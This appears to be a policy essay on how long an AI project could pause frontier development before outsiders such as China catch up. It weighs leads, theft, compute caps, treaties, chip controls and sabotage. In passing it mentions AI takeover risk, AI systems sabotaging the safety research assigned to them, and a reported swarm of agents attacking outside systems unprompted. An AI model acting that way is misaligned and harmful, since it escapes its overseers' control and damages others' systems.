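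Ordinary precautions use up almost none of the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. Under the square-root rule, a 2 percent loss of compute lowers speed by about 1 percent, and at that rate an eight-month lead would last more than 60 years. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason for a project not to test its models. The size of the lead matters when the project wants to stop or slow down a lot.

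### When the outsider has been copying

If the United States stopped, China would have less to copy. If China's speed then fell to 0.6, the eight-month lead would last 8 / 0.6, or about 13 months.

That is close to the estimate by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They put the American lead at four to eight months but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies an average Chinese speed of one-third to two-thirds.

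If the leading project stopped, China would not slow down immediately. Its developers could keep distilling American models already on sale and using methods they had already learned, so they might continue at nearly full speed for several months and slow down only as they got closer to the leader. The project could easily conclude from those first few months that China was not slowing down at all.

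Copying also matters when the project runs at half speed. If China's speed is 0.6 with no American progress to copy and 1 with the usual amount, it might be 0.8 with half the usual amount. The lead then lasts 8 / (0.8 − 0.5), or about 27 months. The project makes about 13 months of progress in that time, so the delay is again about 13 months. On these assumptions, the longest delay possible without losing the lead is L / h at any project speed, where L is the lead in months and h is the outsider's speed with nothing to copy.

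It may be possible to make L larger. IFP thinks that much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the American compute advantage from 10:1 to well over 100:1, which would add several months to the lead. It also cites an industry estimate that blocking distillation would add about seven months. IFP says the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

The seven months from blocking distillation may partly duplicate the extra time that comes from China slowing down. If China no longer copied American models, it would have less reason to slow down when American progress stopped. If China were 15 months behind but moved at a speed of 1 on its own, a full stop would last 15 months, only two months longer than the 13 months in the example with copying. If China still moved at only 0.6 without distillation, the stop would last 25 months. Nobody knows which is closer to the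 truth, so it is unclear how much time a distillation ban would add.

The project also has to decide how much of its lead to keep. If it waited until China caught up, both would be racing with very capable AI, and the gap-over-enmity rule allows almost no safety in a race that close. To restart three months ahead, the project could use only five months of its eight-month lead. At a speed of 0.6, China would take about eight months to close those five months.

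### How theft can end a pause overnight

All of this assumes that the outsider has to develop its own model. If it steals the project's best model, L falls to zero that day, whether the lead was eight months or two years.

The risk also grows with the length of the pause. Suppose an outsider has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing the model. The chance that the lead survives a 12-month pause is 0.95^12, or 54 percent. On average, the lead would last less than nine of the 12 months. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, but Lifland and colleagues consider American companies far from secure against a determined government.

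Anyone who stole a model would still need chips to run it. China has enough to run a stolen model and use it for research, but with a ninth of America's compute, it would probably fall behind again if the United States resumed at full speed. By resuming at full speed, however, the United States would lose its chance to be careful.

Weak security is also a reason to slow down early. If American companies race to superhuman AI and China steals it immediately, they will have sped up China as well as themselves. Lifland and colleagues suggest that holding back on capabilities while working intensively on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. This seems right as long as the security work succeeds, since slowing down would only give thieves more time if the model remained as easy to steal as before.

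### How much time safety work needs

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of a serious failure, if developers used the time to improve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He used to think that slowing down made little sense. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone very much, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

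Amodei changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a pause would have to begin soon to help much.

Kokotajlo's estimate of more than a year depends on who does the research. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if humans alone did it, even a decade would probably be too short. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and thinking 100 times as fast, a few years might be enough. He expects delays to add up because developers may change their basic approach several times before they reach superintelligence.

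The longest estimate comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that it would take "many years" to make the risk very small, even with AI helping with the safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree less than it appears from these numbers, because greatly reducing a risk and making it very small are different goals. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which racing carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and careful regulation lowers it to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Suppose this reduction takes a full year, which is all the time they think the United States could spare, and each further year cuts the risk by the same proportion. The risk would then be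 about 21 percent after two years, 10 percent after a little over three, and 1 percent after almost seven.

These numbers are illustrations, and the second year of safety work might achieve much less than the first, or much more if AIs were doing the research by then. Still, they help clarify the dispute. A two-year lead might be enough if a 20 percent chance of takeover counts as success, but reducing that chance to 1 percent would take far longer than any country's lead over another.

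Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much time they would leave for safety work. He imagines ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secured the lead without such cooperation, and two to nine months if a leading company had to rely on its own lead. An allied project would probably resemble the middle case, but the present American lead over China is eight months, which is closer to what Greenblatt gives a single company.

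### What particular delays would gain

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, generously assuming that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

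| Wait before using new models for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They grow at later stages because the company waits again with each new model. Both analyses use the same model of progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also describes his figures as medians of very wide ranges.

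Anthropic has agreed to try the 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The company is still doing research, so it can start the run with better methods and recover most of the lost time. Lifland suspects that the estimate is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were a week, a project would gain little safety by delaying training runs while its research continued.

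Limiting research compute would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping the share of compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64 percent of its compute this way. By the square-root rule, cutting that to 15 percent would slow its capabilities work to about half speed. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers and do safety research.

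The cap could use up the whole American lead. If China's speed stayed at 1, a year's delay would turn an eight-month lead into a four-month deficit. If China's speed without help is 0.6, the United States could delay 13 months before losing its lead, so a year's delay would leave it barely ahead. The four-month delay from a 60-day wait would use up about half the lead in the worse case and less than a third in the better one.

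Larsen and Dean think the year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to prepare a more durable agreement. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors caps if a government has to choose between a cap and a waiting period, but finds that combining them would probably be best, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

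### Burning the lead

The plan that depends most directly on a large lead is "burn the lead", which the AI Futures Project calls Plan B. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a version in which the US government builds a lead of at least a year and develops the most capable AI that people can still control. The government then stops advancing and uses the lead time for safety research, which the AI systems do themselves.

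Saving the lead until then could make each month of it worth much more than a month today. If AI researchers think 100 times as fast as people, they do over eight years' worth of thinking in a month, though some of that speed would be wasted because experiments take time and people have to check the results. The risks also rise as AI becomes more capable, which is why Lifland and colleagues would rather slow down late in an intelligence explosion than early.

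Waiting has two problems. By the time the AI is useful enough to do the safety research, it may also be able to sabotage that research, so the project would be relying on systems it had not yet shown to be trustworthy. The lead may also have disappeared by then. A thief would gain more from a model that could automate research than from a current one, and the outsider's own AI might speed up its research. If China's speed doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, an eight-month lead would last less than seven months instead of 13.

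China might act before the United States has used up its lead. Marsh's plan includes sabotaging AI projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones, and Marsh acknowledges that Beijing might respond by escalating, perhaps as far as a world war. It is also unclear whether the United States would end up using its AI to dominate China, handing control to AI systems that might not be trustworthy, or seeking a deal after years of hostility, when there would be many more chips to account for. Meanwhile, secrecy would make it easier for American leaders to keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

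Marsh thinks a catastrophe is roughly half as likely under an international agreement. Lifland treats using up the lead through slower development as a fallback. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. This order makes sense, but pausing first would use up part of the lead that the fallback depends on. If talks failed after six months, an eight-month lead would have shrunk to about four months, even with China moving at 0.6 speed.

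### The two memberships compared

The table combines the earlier estimates of each outsider's lag and speed and assumes the project stops completely. In the two-power case, states outside the project start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model about three months behind the frontier. Their speeds come from applying the square-root rule to the earlier chip estimates, relative to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the largest AI data center.

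| Project | Outsider | Months behind | Outsider's speed | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | China now | 3 to 8 | 0.6 to 1 | 3 to 13 months |
| Allied | China after tighter controls | 12 to 24 | 1 | 12 to 24 months |
| Allied | China after stealing the best model | 0 | 0.6 to 1 | None |
| Allied | Russia and others using Chinese open weights | At least 3 | No faster than China | At least as long as against China |
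| Two-power | Coalition of middle powers | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 to 8 months, once organized |
| Two-power | UAE or Saudi Arabia | 3 | 0.4 | 7 months |
| Two-power | France, UK, South Korea, Japan or India | 3 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| Two-power | Russia | 3 | 0.13 | 22 months |
| Two-power | Iran or North Korea | 3 | 0.04 | About 6 years |
| Two-power | Covert program in a member state | 0 | 0.04 to 0.17 | None, but it needs 6 to 22 years to make a year of progress |

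The figure of 12 to 24 months for tighter controls is the lead Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure by 2028. For most states outside a two-power project, the actual time is probably longer than the table shows, because the calculation assumes their researchers are as good as those at the leading companies.

An allied project could pause today for 3 to 13 months without losing its lead. That might be long enough to fix a particular fault, but it would reach the year or two Amodei wants only at the very top of that range, or if the lead grew a lot. It would fall far short of the many years Lifland wants.

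A coalition or the Emirates might catch up with a two-power project within eight months, but those countries are unlikely to risk a disaster just to finish first, and the project could cut off their supply of new chips. Russia is the strongest of the states that might take that risk, and it would need nearly two years to catch up.

A two-power project could also do much better by moving slowly instead of stopping. Russia's speed is 0.13, so a project going at 0.14, or about one-seventh of full speed, would never lose its lead to Russia. It could then spend seven years on work that would take one year at full speed. An allied project cannot do this, because China would gain on it whenever it slowed down substantially.

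Moving slowly rather than stopping matters even more against a covert program, which gets ahead as soon as everyone else stops. The AI Futures Project's Plan A spreads about a year of full-speed progress over the ten years to 2040, so its average speed is 0.1 of full speed. A covert program with 500,000 chips would be slower, at 0.07, but one with 1.5 million would be faster, at 0.12. Kokotajlo's claim in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a covert program could not keep pace is therefore right only for the smaller program.

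### The assumption that matters most

Theft changes the answer most for an allied project, because a successful theft leaves no time to pause. With an eight-month lead and China working at 0.6 of its normal speed, the project can pause for 13 months. If China does not slow down, the pause lasts eight months. If China is only three months behind, as Raschka's comparison of open-weight models suggests, the pause lasts five months even with the slowdown.

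The size of the gap therefore matters more than how much China copies, and the project could also measure it better. A project that believed it was eight months ahead when it was three months ahead would pause for 13 months and find that China had passed it after five months. Lifland and colleagues assume that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but this works only if American intelligence notices China catching up in time.

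The lead a two-power project needs depends most on whether better methods reach the outsiders. Russia's speed of 0.13 assumes that it has to discover new methods with its own chips. If methods kept improving threefold a year elsewhere and Russia could use them all, its speed would be about 0.4, and it would catch up with a stopped project in seven months instead of 22. Plan A's policy of publishing nearly all research could therefore help a hostile state outside the project catch up much sooner. With neither the new methods nor Kimi's weights, Russia would start at least 24 months behind and need about 15 years to catch up.

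## Reducing the pressure from those who stay outside

A joint project can gain time by slowing outsiders down or by giving them less reason to race. It can pay them to hold back, deny them chips and methods, or threaten to stop them by force. If all of that fails, its members need a way to resume development before an outsider overtakes them.

| Response | Whom it reaches best | How fast it works | How it can backfire |
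|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | States that want good AI more than they want to win | Weeks or months of bargaining | Others threaten to race to get a better offer |
| Denial | Anyone short of chips | Months to years | The outsider builds its own chips and grows more hostile |
| Deterrence | Weaker states with large, visible sites | Days for a cyberattack, months or years for sanctions | Retaliation or war |
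| Planned exit | Any outsider, because it changes only what members do | As long as the notice period | Members start racing each other |

### What non-members would get

MacAskill's draft treaty rewards any non-member "in good standing". To qualify, a country must not have attacked a member and must show that it has not trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission. According to Forethought, it could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade, and only members could buy frontier chips.

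Some of the countries best able to build alone would receive the smallest shares of the profit. The treaty reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year, India would receive about $9 billion, Russia $1.1 billion and the United Arab Emirates $330 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that one 100-megawatt data center could bring in more than the Emirates' share in two months.

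Access to the models is worth much more. For a country like France, which is probably a year or two behind the frontier, buying access would clearly be better for most uses than building models alone.

The security promise is weaker because the nine founders would hold 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to decide who is in good standing. They could cut off any non-member without anyone else's votes. They would also control the kill switches on the project's data centers. A state worried about depending on the founders would have little protection if they broke their promise after building superintelligence. Giving some non-members a kill switch would help, although each additional holder could use it for blackmail.

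The offer also does little at first to reduce the pressure from China. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than 1 percent of the treaty's limit, so a Chinese company could remain a close rival while its country collected the benefits. If the project lowered the limit enough to stop that, China would have to give up its frontier developers in exchange for about 0.9 percent of the profits.

Generous terms can also reward threats. MacAskill suggests that democracies could push the United States into sharing control by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", cut corners or sell model weights to China. Once the project existed, non-members could make the same threats to get better terms.

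### Denial and the reaction to it

Some outsiders will refuse any offer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking each one and keeping it away from terrorists and small hostile states. It also proposes protecting model weights and research secrets. Better security helps as soon as it prevents a theft, while chip controls work slowly because outsiders keep the chips they already have.

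MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid members to develop, or publish work on, much more efficient training methods, better AI chips, or ways to train across many hidden sites. These bans would stop outsiders from copying new methods, though they could still invent their own.

In a later paper, Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about two years. With a tenth of the research effort, that tenfold fall would take 21 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or under seven if it slowed only with the square root of effort. Even the shorter time would be a large gain for a project that relies on counting chips.

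The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for restricting information about AI. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever discovered it. But thousands of people at private companies already know how to train frontier models. A ban on sharing this information would also stop much useful work, and it would be incompatible with Plan A, which relies on companies publishing their methods.

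Chip controls have already made a deal with China harder. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI for both countries while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that people in China saw American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to preserve the US lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the discussion as "fear-mongering". Leicht and Singer (2026) think in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's position could change as Chinese companies see more signs of danger in their own models.

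Whether exclusion makes a country race harder is difficult to test, because China would want its own chips even if it were not excluded. But under the gap-over-enmity rule, chip controls let the project maintain a higher safety level only if they widen its gap over an outsider by a larger proportion than they raise the enmity between them. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the project can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls widen the gap to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls slightly, to 0.375.

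Anthropic argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their lead. That seems right for securing model weights, since a country has little basis for objecting to measures that stop it from stealing a model. Chip controls are more provocative, and the project might gain more by offering to relax them in return for restraint.

### Sabotage and military threats

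Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to using AI to dominate them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack first. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, the state could openly attack the power or cooling supplies of the rival's data centers, then bomb the data centers themselves, and finally threaten other targets. Burying a data center would offer some protection but could make construction take three to five times as long.

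An allied project could be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that China would not do nothing while the United States built superintelligence in a desert compound easily visible to satellites. A larger lead would give the project more time to be cautious, but it would also give China more reason to attack. A two-power project would avoid most of this danger because the two governments best able to attack it would both be members.

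Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council orders an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come next. As a last resort, members could sabotage the program, seize its chips or destroy its data centers, as long as they stopped once the danger had passed and did not annex any territory.

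These steps would work much better against small states than against the two leading ones. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the draft, members also agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a state that never signed has not agreed to this.

Such measures have a mixed record. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

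Agreeing on when to act would also be harder with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could sincerely disagree about who was ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if developers believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. Secret sabotage is bad at creating that belief, because a developer that blames its failed run on bad luck has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. Another developer might mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage and retaliate.

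The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

Required prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 12, and one with a 10 percent chance only if the prize is at least 910. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore make striking first a very bad bet. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the loser of an AI race, because the winner would be too powerful to punish. If so, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds, while the evidence is still uncertain. If Fearon is right that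 nuclear weapons would still deter a country with AGI, there is less need to attack early.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if the other was clearly in an intelligence explosion. Threats of force therefore seem credible against a state like Iran, much less so against Russia, and extremely dangerous against China.

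### Rules for starting again

Members will be reluctant to stop if they cannot restart when an outsider gets close. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement in which NATO countries and China limit the compute used in training, while some weaker states stay out. It distinguishes conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement. The arms control and environmental treaties it surveys mainly set out how a country can leave, and none specifies what would count as success.

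Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit, including protection against rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could leave with four months' notice.

The four months come from a scenario in which an outsider has just acquired enough chips to match the members' limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build. If the outsider then trained for six months, it would have its model after ten months. A member that gave notice on the first day would be free to resume after four months, six months before the outsider finished.

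MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so the same member could not leave until two months after the outsider finished. The member would also have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Withdrawal is therefore useless as a response to an outsider, and MIRI relies on sanctions and force instead. The rule protects much better, however, against a member that simply wants to race.

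A short notice period for withdrawal makes it easier for a government to leave over a false alarm. If one government left a two-power project, it would again be racing its most capable rival, and it would probably have left because of a much weaker one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

In most cases, a better clause would let members raise the limit together, just fast enough to stay ahead of the strongest outsider. They would keep inspecting each other, and no member would gain an advantage over another from a warning about an outsider. They would have to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a higher limit, or one member could exaggerate the threat to get one.

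### Who keeps the lead

The United States and China could both want a slowdown and still disagree about who should be ahead afterward. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to research and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

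A deal that makes disaster less likely can leave both the United States and China better off than racing. Suppose both governments think racing carries a 30 percent risk of disaster and a deal 10 percent. They value a disaster at 0 and all the benefits of safe AI at 1. If both expect the United States to win 80 percent of the races that avoid disaster, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, to the United States and 0.14 to China. The deal is worth 0.9 in total, so both gain from it if the United States receives between about 62 and 84 percent of the benefits and China receives the rest.

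Now suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40 percent. The United States wants at least 0.63 and China at least 0.28, for a total of 0.91, which is slightly more than the deal can provide. If both came to believe that racing carried a 40 percent risk of disaster, the total would fall to 0.78 and a deal would be possible again. Overconfidence about winning can therefore prevent a deal even when both sides fear a disaster, but a greater fear of disaster can offset that overconfidence.

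Good monitoring makes a deal safer and so leaves more to divide, which means Friedman slightly overstates his case when he says that verification cannot make an unacceptable distribution of benefits acceptable. But he is right that verification gives neither side a reason to keep accepting the deal as power shifts. China, for example, might use the slowdown to catch up and then leave. Plan A's threat to destroy data centers only partly addresses this. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat would apply to compute added since the deal, so China would lose its new chips but keep everything it had learned from American research.

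The United States and China did not seem close to a bargain in September 2026. President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted serious talks about the safety of frontier models but that an agreement was "a long way" off.

Friedman would start with smaller steps that either side could reverse, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centers, and some relief from export controls if China met certain conditions. This seems more realistic than a single grand bargain, because the two sides would not have to settle at the start who leads. But going step by step would take longer, and each year of delay would leave more unrecorded chips to find.

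### From a warning to a response

Suppose a two-power project has stopped training new models. A Gulf state outside it has 200,000 H100-equivalents and secretly starts improving Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is three months behind the frontier. By the square-root rule, the state works at 0.43 of full speed. Two months later, foreign companies report that the state has taken back the chips they were renting. By then, the project's lead has shrunk to about 2.1 months.

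The table compares what the project could do next. It assumes that the state would otherwise receive another 500,000 H100-equivalents a year.

| Response | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Gone 4.2 months after the warning |
| Stop chip deliveries | Gone after 5 months |
| Stop deliveries and halt the state's training for two months with a cyberattack | Gone after 7 months |
| Reach a deal in two months that ends the state's training | 1.3 months left for as long as the deal holds |
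| Members resume together after one month, at the state's speed | 1.7 months left, but the pause is over |
| One member withdraws with four months' notice | 0.4 months left when it can resume |

Stopping chip deliveries gains less than a month because the state already has enough chips to catch up. It is still worth doing immediately, since the project can then offer to resume them. A cyberattack gains more time but might turn a state that only wanted a better model into an enemy. Four months' notice is much too long here because this state, unlike the outsider in Finke's scenario, does not need to build anything.

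The project can keep both its lead and the pause only if it reaches a deal with the state. It should stop deliveries on the first day, then offer chips and access to its models if the state lets inspectors confirm that it has stopped training. The project should provide model access only after the inspection, because the state could otherwise use distillation to close the remaining gap. Members should prepare to resume together if there is no deal after two months. Waiting that long would shorten their lead by about 0.4 months compared with resuming after one month, a small loss for a good chance of continuing the pause.

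An allied project facing China would have more time to talk. With an eight-month lead and China moving at 60% of full speed, two months of negotiations would use up only 1.2 months of that lead. But China would want much more than a delivery of chips, and a cyberattack to gain time could start a war.
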